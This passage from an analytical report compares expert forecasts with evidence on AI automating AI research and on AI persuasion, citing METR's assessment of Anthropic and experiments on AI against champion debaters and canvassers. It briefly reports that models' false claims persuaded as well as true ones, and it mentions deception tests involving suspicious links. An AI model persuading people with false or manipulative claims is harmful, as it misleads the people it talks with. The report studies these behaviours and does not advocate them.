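The search also bears on the argument that errors compound. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. By September, agents could work for most of a day and produce something useful. The structure of the task probably helped. The work was spread over hundreds of sessions, so a mistake in one might lose a lead or create a false one but would seldom ruin the rest. A long chain of experiments, each based on the result of the last, would be a harder test.

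### Replicating and writing a paper

A model can in principle carry out a whole AI research project entirely on a computer. Many insiders expected progress in automating this research to follow from progress in programming. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues in 2025 described a path from AI that writes code to AI that does research, and one said that a model that is excellent at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

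The first benchmark results for replication were low. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code. It divides the work into 8,316 small requirements, each graded separately, and the best agent in the original tests met 21% of them. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning met only 41% after 48 hours of work, while the best model tested on those papers met 27%.

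Those models are now far out of date. Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Within months METR measured about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview. Replication also gives a system a clear target, because it can compare its numbers with the published ones. A leading company that spent a year on the problem could very probably build a system that replicates good papers as well as a competent researcher does, so AI has most likely reached this milestone about nine years early. The evidence is indirect, and a company might have such a system without announcing it. Seventeen of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected developers to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal or government use.

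AI-written papers began to pass peer review in 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Its AI Scientist-v2 system had produced the ideas, experiments and text. Reviewers scored one paper highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conference does. Later that year, the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for language research, accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from the startup Intology. Intology said people had helped only with things like figures and formatting.

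ESPAI respondents expected AI to write a "high-quality" machine-learning paper in 2042. AI met that standard about 17 years early if acceptance at a leading venue is enough. But if "high-quality" means that other researchers will build on the paper, one acceptance is weak evidence, because reviewers disagree a lot and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed. However, the survey asked what a lab could build, and by late 2026 a leading lab could very likely build a system that writes ordinary publishable papers.

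### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Chenglei Si and his colleagues at Stanford ran two experiments to test whether AI has good research ideas, which acceptance rates don't measure. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote ideas on set topics, an AI system produced ideas on the same topics, and experts rated both without knowing the source. They rated the AI's ideas more novel (5.6 on a ten-point scale, against 4.8 for the human ideas) but perhaps slightly less feasible.

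In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the group tested whether this advantage lasted. Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or AI, and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Reviewers then judged the finished projects. Scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

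This supports the argument about feedback better than any of the forecasts did. Experts who read a proposal could not tell how it would turn out, so a system trained on their first impressions would learn to produce ideas that sound good to experts. It would need results to learn which ideas turn out well, and each result took a researcher more than 100 hours to produce.

Like Ai2's simulation, the first study found little variety in the AI's ideas. The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. Both experiments used AI-generated ideas from 2024, though, and 43 projects is a small sample. Newer models may have better ideas, and agents that can run experiments would greatly reduce the cost of testing them.

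### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on that last possibility comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

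METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the result varies with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
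| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The third figure is noticeably lower. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress and make the acceleration look larger than it is. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

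METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the current acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises redactions. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and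 a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

Other evidence points the same way, though each piece is weak. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't show that total output rose eightfold. But he calculates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done, under standard economic models and if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In METR (2026), a survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but the gap between speed and value is plausible, since finishing more tasks helps less if the added tasks matter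 less.

Doubling the pace of progress probably takes much more than doubling the work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so their growth rates add. If each had contributed one unit of growth a year, doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute would require better algorithms to contribute three units, three times as much as before.

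Testing new algorithms also takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate at which researchers improve algorithms is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Tripling that rate without more computing power would take nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed exponents. In informal polls at Anthropic, some staff put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these answers little weight.

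If Cotra is roughly right, researchers may already be getting through ten times as much work with AI while models improve only twice as fast, because the work still depends on feedback from expensive experiments. That is still far from the standstill some forecasters expected. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), even Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

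METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this might soon change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck in computing power or data that would stop the acceleration. METR also warns that the doubling may not extend to "messy" tasks, in which success is hard to define, and choosing what to work on is one of these.

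### Slow laboratories or limited models

Someone who expects rapid progress can reply that biology is slow for everybody, and that the delay comes from laboratory work rather than the models. Much of this is true. Designing a binder used to take protein engineers months, and testing one still takes weeks. Suppose design takes twelve weeks and testing four. If AI reduces design to a day, the project takes about four weeks instead of sixteen. That is about four times as fast, but further improvements in design can't make it much faster. In general, if testing takes a share s of the original time, AI that speeds up only the rest can make the project at most 1/s times as fast.

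One way to tell the two kinds of delay apart is by how much a scientist learns from each experiment. If AI were causing the delay, its designs should fail more often than those of human experts and waste laboratory time. The opposite seems to have happened in protein binding, where Claude's success rate was about twice the usual one. For this kind of problem, the laboratory is now the main constraint, and the automated laboratories that one LEAP panelist imagined could ease it.

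The reply works less well for other parts of science. Anthropic blames some of the difficulty in biology on databases that agents can't navigate. An agent that takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, or confuses similarly named segments of a virus, can get a worthless answer. Better databases would help, but specialists who know the pitfalls already work with the existing ones, so part of the problem lies in the models.

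AI research is a stronger counterexample because it involves no cells, chemicals or patients. If laboratory work were the only obstacle, AI should already be able to do the most important AI research without people. It contributes a great deal but can't do that yet. Computing power may explain part of the shortfall, but the rest seems to be weak judgement, such as in deciding which expensive experiment to run.

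Some arguments for late dates have therefore held up better than others. Slow feedback limits progress, though by less than many forecasters supposed, and even better models can't produce discoveries in biology in less time than the necessary physical experiments take. The belief that people will have to choose the questions has held up best so far. People chose the protein targets, wrote the brief for the enzyme search and set the direction of Anthropic's research. The agent that noticed a repeating pattern in viral DNA is the closest to an exception, but it is also the example whose independence is most in doubt.

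## What counts as complex social persuasion, and why experts thought it hard to automate

Persuasion works only if another person changes what they think or do, and that person may be suspicious, stubborn or already committed to the other side. By contrast, whether a proof is correct or a protein binds to its target does not depend on anyone's opinion. Many experts expected the difficulty of winning people over to keep machines out of jobs that depend on persuasion. But they mostly judged whole occupations, which involve very different kinds of persuasion.

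### Persuasion and things that resemble it

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, while leaving them free to refuse. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a study of which jobs machines could take over, used a similar definition from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what occupations require: "persuading others to change their minds or behavior". O*NET defines negotiation as "bringing others together and trying to reconcile differences". Most negotiators also try to persuade, but they can reconcile differences without changing anybody's mind. For example, two firms may agree on a price halfway between their offers and both still think it unfair.

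Plain information can change behaviour too. A traveller who learns that the 9:15 train is cancelled takes the 9:45, but the railway wasn't trying to persuade anyone to take it. A persuader has a goal and chooses what to say to reach it. A car salesperson's pitch is still persuasion even if everything in it is true, as long as the salesperson picked the facts that would help sell the car.

Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, for example through lies, false urgency or a hidden identity. People disagree about where it begins. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* describes manipulation as a difficult problem for developers because it can serve good ends, and quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, who gives the example of "persuading people to change bad habits". Many people would call that ordinary persuasion. The distinction between manipulation and persuasion matters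 a great deal for ethics but less for forecasts of ability, because a system that convinces people by lying has still convinced them.

AI could also influence people without having a goal, a case that doesn't fit these definitions well. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, worries that a model much of the world talks to could gradually convince its users of something without anyone intending it. Such influence would also be hard to measure, because a tester has to know the intended outcome before counting successes.

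### What makes persuasion complex

Some persuasion is much harder than the rest, for people as well as machines. A persuader may have to adapt to a particular person with unusual reasons for refusing. The effort may take months, so that early promises and mistakes affect later discussions. Several parties may be involved, and an argument that wins over one can offend another. Opponents may argue the other side at the same time. The person being persuaded may also lose money, status or safety by agreeing.

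These features vary a good deal across a cold call selling a phone contract, a peace negotiation, and a single conversation in which a chatbot argues for a tax policy.

| | Sales call | Peace negotiation | One chat about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to the person | A little, around a script | Constantly | Possible, using what the person types |
| Duration | Minutes | Months or years | Minutes |
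| Parties | Usually one customer | Governments, armed groups and their supporters | One |
| Opposition | Reluctance, perhaps a rival offer | Organised, from people who gain by fighting on | Only the person's own objections |
| Cost of agreeing | The price | Territory, power, perhaps lives | Almost nothing |

The peace negotiation is complex in every respect. The policy chat is hardly complex at all, because the person being persuaded can move ten points on a questionnaire's scale without losing anything. The sales call falls between them, and its complexity depends on the product. Selling a scanner to a hospital, for example, might take a year and involve doctors, accountants and two competing manufacturers.

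A general scheme for classifying work gives similar results. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) rate a task on how much knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another and how much context it needs. They call a task complex if it is demanding on at least three of these. The policy chat would probably count as simple, since its goal is clear and it needs little context. More than 70% of the experiments on AI at work that they reviewed used simple tasks, so good results in experiments may be weak evidence of how AI performs on complex work.

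Their scheme leaves out opposition, however, which is much of what separates persuasion from other difficult work. The person being persuaded may look for reasons to resist. It seems best to treat complexity as a matter of degree and to ask which of the five features each forecast or experiment includes.

### From 70 labels to 702 occupations

Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, made the best-known expert judgement that social skills would hold back automation. They argued that, with enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task outside three areas, which they called bottlenecks. These were perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, which covers persuasion, negotiation and care.

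To turn this into numbers, they chose nine O*NET variables. Four describe social intelligence (persuasion, negotiation, social perceptiveness, and assisting and caring for others), two describe creativity (originality and fine arts), and three describe physical work. For nearly all of them, O*NET rates the level of skill an occupation needs. Its examples for manual dexterity are screwing in a light bulb (low) and performing open-heart surgery (high).

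With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then read the O*NET descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most sure about, and labelled each one 1 if machines could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They judged whether, given plenty of data, the tasks could be specified well enough to "be performed by state of the art computer-controlled equipment". Read literally, this test covers only the machines of 2013. The forecast comes from the argument about bottlenecks, which they expected to last.

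A program called a classifier learned from these labels how the nine scores relate to automation, and then estimated a probability for all 702 occupations in the study. For an occupation with scores x, it calculates a number f(x), which can be positive or negative, and converts it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an f of 2 gives about 88%, and an f of −2 gives about 12%. The method for finding f, a Gaussian process, assumes that occupations with similar scores have similar values of f. An occupation's probability therefore depends mainly on the labelled occupations it resembles, and one that resembles none of them gets a probability near 50%.

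Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and compared its output with the labels of the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled safe, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. A simpler model, in which each variable adds or subtracts a fixed amount, scored 0.827.

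This test shows that the researchers' labels followed a consistent pattern in the O*NET scores, which is all Frey and Osborne say it verified. It doesn't show that the labels were right, since a group that was consistently wrong about persuasion would have done just as well.

### What the scores imply about persuasion

The study found that 47% of American employment was in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, and another 33% was in occupations below 30%. Jobs in the lowest-risk group required much more persuasion, with an average level of 48 on O*NET's scale, compared with 35 in the middle group and 32 in the highest-risk group.

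The averages for originality were almost the same (51, 35 and 32), and those for negotiation followed the same pattern. Jobs that need a lot of persuasion, such as chief executive, tend to need these other abilities too, so the averages can't show that persuasion by itself made a job safe.

The estimates for particular occupations are more informative.

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
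| Telemarketers | 99% |
| Retail salespersons | 92% |
| Insurance sales agents | 92% |
| Advertising sales agents | 54% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% |
| Arbitrators, mediators and conciliators | 6% |
| Chief executives | 1.5% |
| Sales engineers | 0.4% |

In 2013, Frey and Osborne ranked telemarketers as the most automatable of 702 occupations and sales engineers, who sell technical products, among the least. They explain that jobs such as telemarketing involve dealing with people but don't necessarily take much social intelligence. Frey and Osborne did more than any other experts to spread the idea of a social bottleneck, but they still expected machines to take over scripted persuasion early and only complex persuasion late.

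The classifier did not always draw that line sensibly. It gave real estate agents an 86% probability of being automatable, although they help people with what is often the largest purchase of their lives. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them 94%. Frey and Osborne designed it to correct labels that seemed mistaken given the overall pattern, but in this case the original label looks more plausible.

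Frey and Osborne did not attach dates to their probabilities, although they suggested reading them as a rough timeline. They were more definite in the text, where they judged machines unlikely to replace people in work that needs social intelligence "over the next decade or two", that is, until some time between 2023 and 2033. They declined to estimate how long it would take to overcome the bottlenecks after that.

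### Criticism of the method

Frey and Osborne estimated the chance that machines could do an entire job. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, complain that readers can only believe or doubt the resulting percentages. They ask whether "87% automatable" means that machines can do 87% of a job's tasks completely or that each task is 87% automatable. It means neither, but they are right that a single number hides which parts of a job are hard.

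They tried to recover those parts by estimating each task's share of the working day from O*NET's records of how often workers do it. They then looked for task probabilities that would add up to the job's original score while giving related tasks similar probabilities. For judges, whose score was 40%, instructing juries came out as fully automatable and settling disputes between lawyers as not automatable at all, which fits the idea of a social bottleneck. But writing decisions on cases came out at 100%, and researching legal issues and writing opinions at 0%, which is hard to believe.

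The method was better at finding scores that looked out of place. Frey and Osborne had given compensation and benefits managers a 96% probability of automation, but an estimate based on related tasks in other jobs was 9%, which the critics found more believable. However, because all the task estimates start from Frey and Osborne's scores, they could not show whether those scores were too high or too low overall.

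Later research casts more doubt on the 2013 picture, in which well-paid, highly educated occupations appeared safest. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six more recent projections with one of its own. The projections disagree widely, but in those published since 2020, exposure to AI rises with an occupation's pay and complexity.

A job could be rated as exposed to AI even if machines had not overcome the social bottleneck, because "exposure" usually means that AI could do or help with some of the job's tasks. A lawyer may be highly exposed because AI can draft contracts, even if no machine could win over a jury. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that such measures focus on technical feasibility and leave out the legal, economic and social limits on AI's use. In persuasion, some of those limits are part of the task, because a persuader has to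 deal with whatever makes people unwilling to listen.

### The few forecasts with dates

ESPAI supplied most of the forecasts that gave dates for research, but none of its 39 tasks requires a machine to change anyone's mind. Even the seven tasks that Grace and colleagues added in 2023 concern software, machine learning, mathematics and house wiring.

The closest task is telephone banking, in which a machine has to handle one-off requests as well as a human operator, "without annoying customers more than humans". Respondents gave machines at least even odds of doing this within ten years. The task takes tact and some adapting to the caller, but no persuasion, because the caller wants the help.

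Of the four occupations in the survey, retail salesperson is the closest to complex social persuasion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2016 researchers expected AI to outperform people at retail work by 2031, but to write a bestselling book only by 2049 and to work as a surgeon only by 2053. By 2023 the date for retail had moved later. These answers show at least that researchers did not think dealing with customers would be one of the last things people did better than AI.

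They show little about persuasion beyond that. A shop assistant also stocks shelves, takes payments and finds the right size, and many customers have decided to buy something before they come in. A late date could reflect the difficulty of building a robot to do the physical work. The survey also excludes work in which being human is an advantage, which may remove much of what makes a good salesperson persuasive.

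Google DeepMind commissioned more direct forecasts for its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Professional forecasters predicted when models would score highly on its tests, some of which measured persuasion and deception, and mostly expected high scores before 2030. In the persuasion and deception tests, a chatbot might try to get a participant to click on a suspicious link or give part of a payment to charity. Donating costs the participant real money, but each attempt is a short conversation with one person, so the forecasts concern fairly simple persuasion.

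Other experts have rated AI's current social ability without predicting its future. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published five-level scales of AI ability, with level 5 matching human ability. It placed the AI of late 2024 at level 2 for social interaction and level 3 for language. The social interaction scale covers skills such as recognising emotions and remembering earlier encounters, which matter more in a long negotiation than in a single written argument. Because they rated language higher, the experts seem to have seen fluent language as only part of social skill.

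### Why social skill looked safe

Frey and Osborne argued mainly that machines could not read people in real time. Recognising natural emotion as it happens was still hard for computers in 2013, and responding to it intelligently was harder. The economist David Deming argued something similar in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017). He wrote that people work out what others are thinking and react to it largely without conscious effort, and that computers were poor at imitating this.

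But much persuasion happens in writing, where there are no faces to read, and a persuader can often ask what the other person thinks. Asking works less well when people have a reason to hide their thoughts. A negotiator who would settle for half won't say so, and a mediator has to infer it from small signs, such as which demand the negotiator has stopped repeating.

Frey and Osborne answered the point about writing with the Loebner Prize, an annual contest, running since 1990, in which judges had typed conversations with a program and a person and tried to tell which was which. The best programs had failed to convince the judges. Frey and Osborne put this down largely to a lack of common sense, the mass of everyday knowledge that people have but find difficult to put into words. They assumed that someone would have to supply this knowledge to the machine. They also considered getting round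 the problem by scanning a human brain and copying it into a computer, but thought this unlikely to work within a decade or two.

This argument has held up worst, because language models learn a great deal of unstated background from ordinary text. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the first "glimmer" of a machine passing for human in conversation. But passing for human is a low standard for a persuader, since most humans are not especially persuasive.

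Tacit social knowledge is a harder obstacle to overcome. It is more local than common sense and includes who may contradict whom in a meeting, or what it means when a government takes three weeks to reply. In Deming's model, social skills make it easier for people to work together because they help them divide tasks according to what each does best. He found that jobs with a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. This is good evidence that the computers of those decades did not replace social skill, but we can infer little from it about later machines that learn from examples.

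Altman himself thought in October 2025 that this obstacle remained. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him in an interview how OpenAI learned to work with countries such as Saudi Arabia, where people expect different things from a deal. Altman said the company brought in experts and that he would be very surprised if GPT-6 made them unnecessary. He added that OpenAI already had a test for something very close to this kind of knowledge.

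Machines have far more examples of conversation to learn from than examples of good research taste, but the conversation examples usually lack the outcome. A newspaper column doesn't record which readers changed their minds, and the most instructive talks between governments or companies are often confidential. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could learn from their reactions, but a user who says "good point" may not have changed their mind.

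Unlike the other arguments, the argument from trust concerns the audience. Altman said that people trust other people far more than AI, "even if they shouldn't", and may want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better. If so, a machine could use the same words as the best human persuader and still fail. A human mediator can also have a reputation to lose or a government that will stand behind a promise, which words alone can't provide.

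Altman gave evidence against this too, saying that users consistently named ChatGPT as the product they trusted most from a large technology company, even when it made many more mistakes than it does now. He is not a neutral witness, because he runs the company that makes it, and trusting a product to recommend a hotel is different from trusting it to end a war. People might also trust a machine more on some subjects, for instance if they expect a human adviser to judge them or to want a commission. A human therefore seems most needed when somebody has to guarantee an agreement, and least needed when the listener only wants a good argument.

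### The opposite forecast

In a post on 25 October 2023, the month of the largest ESPAI round, Altman said he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might have strange results (Lee 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). He gave no reasons in the post and predicted only the order of events, not their dates, so he could prove right whether general intelligence arrives in 2030 or 2080.

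There are reasonable grounds to think a machine could be very persuasive without being good at everything else, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without being able to do unrelated tasks. Unlike a scientific theory, a persuasive argument doesn't have to fit the facts. A machine can also draw on arguments from every side of a subject, respond patiently for as long as needed, and hold millions of conversations at once.

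Altman's forecast also conflicts less with Frey and Osborne's than it appears to. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do every task in a job such as mediation, while Altman was talking about one ability. A chatbot might argue better than any human and still be unable to run a peace negotiation, because it has no standing with the two sides and hasn't been told what they said in private. The two forecasts would conflict directly only over long, contested, high-stakes persuasion, and Altman's post doesn't specify any kind of persuasion.

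"Superhuman" is also ambiguous. It could mean persuading one person better than an average human does, persuading them better than the best human does, or reaching far more people than any human could, which may require no unusual skill.

Cowen raised a different objection in 2025. He said that, as a professor, he finds people "pretty hard to persuade", so he worries about AI persuasion less than many of his friends do. If listeners hardly ever change their minds, the best persuader will move only a few more of them than an average one does, and a machine could become superhuman at persuasion without making much difference to any single conversation.

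Altman replied only that he hoped Cowen was right. But his worry was about a model that a large part of the world talks to, and he said in the same interview that about 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT each week. If it changed the minds of 1% of those users on some issue, that would be about eight million people, even if the rest were as hard to persuade as Cowen's students.

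## Experiments that compare AI and human persuaders

Researchers have had AI models argue with tens of thousands of people, which tests Cowen's view that people are hard to persuade. In a single written conversation, the best models now change opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. Researchers have much less evidence about persuasion that takes months, involves several parties or requires the listener to make a sacrifice, and some of that evidence favours human persuaders.

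### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk with a persuader, and then rate it again. A randomly chosen control group talks about something unrelated, because people's answers change between two surveys even when nobody argues with them. If the average rating rises from 40 to 55 in the persuasion group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuader's effect is 13 points.

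An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points or that a few people moved much further. It doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead count how many participants would vote for the policy. This can give a bigger number for the same change of opinion, because people near the middle can change sides after only a small shift. Others divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary, to compare results from different scales.

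People also give up nothing when they answer with a rating. To find out whether they will act, some researchers ask them to sign a real petition, or pay them a small bonus and let them donate any part of it to charity.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had an AI model talk with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The conversations weakened those beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of this kind. If beliefs follow a bell curve, an effect of that size leaves a typical believer less convinced than about two-thirds of the people who had no such conversation.

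Francesco Salvi and colleagues then had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Bailey (2025) explains in *Chatbots Win the Debate* that in some debates, the debaters received basic facts about their opponents, such as age, job and politics. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* reports that GPT-4 outperformed people in 64% of debates, and that with personal information it was 81% more likely to shift opinions. Both figures probably describe the same result, since odds of 64 to 36 are about 1.8 to 1. Also in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found that a model was more persuasive even than people they paid for succeeding.

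The largest early study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a model persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about political issues, 707 in all. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points.

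Two techniques that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's experiences before arguing. Even so, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About two-fifths of the effect remained after a month.

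### AI against champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and 295 human persuaders. In the first three, each pair discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

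The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The experts could research the issues beforehand and compete for bonuses of £1,000. They faced models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had instructions to rely on information.

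In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. The debaters' effect was 6 points smaller. In a separate test, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI. No individual human persuader appeared more persuasive than AI.

The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Another group of participants talked to an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length.

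| Persuader | Words per message | Time before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

Coaching narrowed the gap between the human debaters and the AI but did not close it. The coached debaters tied with the AI when it was slowed down, so much of its advantage seems to come from how much a model can write in 15 minutes.

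Some of the rules made the AI's advantage larger than it might be elsewhere. Nobody could paste in text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, whereas a campaign worker texting voters could use prepared paragraphs. All the pairs were also strangers, while a friend or family doctor starts with the listener's trust. But it would be odd to discount the AI's speed altogether, since speed is a real advantage in written persuasion.

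The fourth experiment compared the donations raised by Claude Opus 4.6 and by 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking for about ten minutes, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The ratio of about three to one is imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference is much better established.

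Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Cowen was partly right, since even the best persuaders mostly failed to change people's minds for long.

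### Reading people or supplying facts

Frey and Osborne expected persuasion to stay difficult for machines because they were poor at reading people. For opinions about policy, the models seem to have largely avoided this problem by giving people a lot of information.

Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people. They suggest several explanations, including that a long list of claims is more likely to contain the argument that works on a particular listener. If that is right, a persuader who can make more claims has less need to guess which ones will matter to the listener.

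Warmth seems to have mattered less. Slowing the AI down lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their sense of being understood by about 7. They rated the slower AI as more human, but it persuaded them less, so the AI's effectiveness did not come from seeming human. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), a spoken experiment with 616 people, found that the model flattered or accommodated almost everyone, but that this was not associated with whether people changed their minds.

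This explanation is limited because the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone. Capping speed and length also changes much else about a conversation. The number of claims also doesn't measure their relevance, and a model has to understand an objection before it can answer it. When held to human speed and length, AI still did as well as coached champions, which it could hardly have done if it understood people badly.

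Some of the factual claims were false, and these were about as persuasive as the accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The 2025 experiments had already shown that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The idea that AI persuades people by giving them facts explains actions much less well than opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment). An instruction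 to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. The best instruction for getting signatures raised it by 23.7 points. It let the model combine methods, such as helping people plan how to act or getting them to agree to something small first.

The petition conversations mostly influenced people who already supported the cause. Sympathisers may not need new facts to act, and all eight strategies worked fairly well, so it is unclear why AI beat the canvassers at raising donations. For the donation conversations, the AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it above the canvassers on emotion, commitment and every other method the researchers asked about. People who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation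 more highly.

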